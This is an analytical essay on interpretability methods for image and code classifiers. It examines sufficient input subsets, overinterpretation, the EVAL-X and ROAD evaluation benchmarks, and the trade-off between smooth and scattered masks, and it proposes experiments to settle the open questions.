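To settle the question, researchers could assign each CIFAR-10 photograph a random class and search for 51 pixels that make the original network predict that class. They would then train a new network to predict the assigned classes from these subsets and test it on new photographs prepared the same way. A photograph contains no information about a randomly assigned class, so any accuracy above chance (10%) must come from the choice of pixels. If the new network scored around 92%, the original retraining result would no longer be evidence of signals in the dataset. The objection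 would be much weaker if the score were around 10%.

Another test would take less compute because it needs no new training. Carter and colleagues already have networks trained on random 5% subsets, but they report results only for random subsets and whole images. Running these networks on the subsets the search chose would be a version of EVAL-X. A low score would suggest that the chosen pixels contain little evidence that a network can use without first learning how the search selects pixels.

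A high score would be harder to interpret. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations of film reviews by picking words typical of the model's predicted label, without using the model in any other way. Ten such words gave 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, and longer lists reached 92.5%. The words were good evidence for the label, but the model may have relied on other words.

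### Size as a warning sign

Because people did better on larger subsets, Carter and colleagues treat a larger SIS as a sign of less overinterpretation. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold. This is surprising because the networks were less confident on the misclassified images, so it should have been harder to remove pixels and still reach the threshold.

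Kelly and colleagues found the opposite when they used ReX to compare 15 ImageNet classifiers. After they allowed for differences between the models, the subsets for misclassified images were larger by 2.6% of the image area. The studies used different images, networks and searches, and ReX sets no confidence threshold. Kelly and colleagues suggest using subset size to flag doubtful predictions, but because the direction of the effect is in dispute, anyone who tries this has to calibrate it for their model and search.

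Averaging the outputs of several networks in an ensemble made the subsets larger, and so did input dropout, which blanks a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. Ensembling also raised ResNet18's accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1%. Input dropout lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points on ordinary test images but raised it by 5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other damage.

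The gain on damaged images is useful, but the larger subsets are weaker evidence of better reasoning. Pixels that are sufficient for one network are rarely sufficient for another, so an ensemble needs enough pixels for several networks at once, even if each member is as prone to overinterpretation as before. Subset size also depends on how a network's confidence is scaled. When Carter and colleagues rescaled the networks' confidence to match their actual accuracy, without changing which class came first, the average SIS grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image for ResNet18 and from 2.2% to 8.3% for VGG16. The 8.3% figure is rough because only 23 test images still reached the threshold for VGG16.

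The comparison by Kelly and colleagues is also evidence against treating small subsets as a defect. The smallest subsets came from the largest ConvNext and EVA models, which classified about 89% of the photographs correctly. The three Inception models had the largest subsets and classified 80% to 84% correctly. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the large models may have overfitted, but also that small subsets may be a sign of a model that handles masked images well. The second explanation fits the accuracy figures better, and missingness bias could explain the larger subsets.

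They also measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for two subsets with no pixels in common and 1 for identical ones. Between the best models of the five architectures, it averaged 0.14 to 0.30. They conclude that the models concentrate on different parts of the image. But one photograph often has several sufficient subsets for a single model, so the subsets found by two searches on the same model might not overlap much either. The study used the same random seed throughout and doesn't report the overlap between repeated searches on one model.

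### Text and code

Backward selection found sensible subsets in beer reviews and DNA sequences, which supports the view that the strange subsets it finds in photographs reflect something about image classifiers. The comparison with reviews is imperfect, though, because a single pixel, unlike a word, has almost no meaning on its own.

*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports overinterpretation in language models that work with code. The tasks were finding code that matches a description, summarising code, and detecting duplicate bug reports. Li and colleagues trained models on inputs with 15%, 40% or 80% of the text masked, and separately on sufficient input subsets. Performance changed by less than 10% between the lowest and highest masking rates, although people could no longer understand the text once 40% was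 masked. They found the same problem in three general language models (GPT, BERT and XLNet), and report that using ensembles and masking whole words instead of fragments both reduced it.

When a model is trained on sufficient subsets, the choice of which words to keep may reveal the answer, the same problem as with photographs. The fixed masking rates avoid this, but the remaining text may still be useful. One technical term may be enough to find the right piece of code, even if the sentence around it has become unreadable.

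### Readable masks and scattered evidence

The smoothness penalty prevents artifacts and also makes gradient masks easier to read. Jethani and colleagues (2021) note that people generally find smooth selections easier to interpret than separate pixels. Carter and colleagues reply that a network may rely entirely on pixels that mean nothing to people. A faithful method should then return those pixels, while a method that favours what people expect may persuade them that the network works as intended.

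This is a strong argument against requiring a mask to cover the object, but a weaker one against requiring it to be smooth. Many of the shortcuts people worry about are solid regions, such as a ruler, a plate or a strip of sky, and a smooth mask can mark these as easily as it marks a mole or a pizza. Smoothness hides only evidence spread over separate pixels, which is how the CIFAR-10 subsets look.

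The study shows how networks respond to such scattered evidence when everything else is blank, but it is still unclear whether they use that evidence when given the whole photograph. In its ImageNet examples, the search often removed the most conspicuous parts of the object first, so the network could do without them while the rest was visible. It may still have used them, because several parts of a photograph can support the same class, and whichever is removed first will seem unnecessary.

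Smooth masks can also leak the class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that covering a pair of sunglasses exactly leaves a hole shaped like sunglasses, and that a network can use that shape to predict the class. A preservation mask that follows the outline of an object has the same weakness.

The standard benchmarks don't settle the dispute either. Rong and colleagues proposed a test called ROAD, which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that it is harder to tell which pixels were removed. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adopted it for this reason. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring an importance map usually improved its ROAD score. Blurring cannot add information about the network, so the improvement must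 come from the shape of the removed area. A solid patch is harder to reconstruct from its neighbours than a single missing pixel.

A fairer comparison would find a smooth subset and a scattered one of equal size for the same network, then test both on several backgrounds and on copies of the photograph shifted by a pixel or two. If the scattered subset fails after a shift that does not change the network's decision on the whole photograph, it probably depended on an exact arrangement that the network does not normally need. If it still works, a smooth mask would have left out evidence the network can use.
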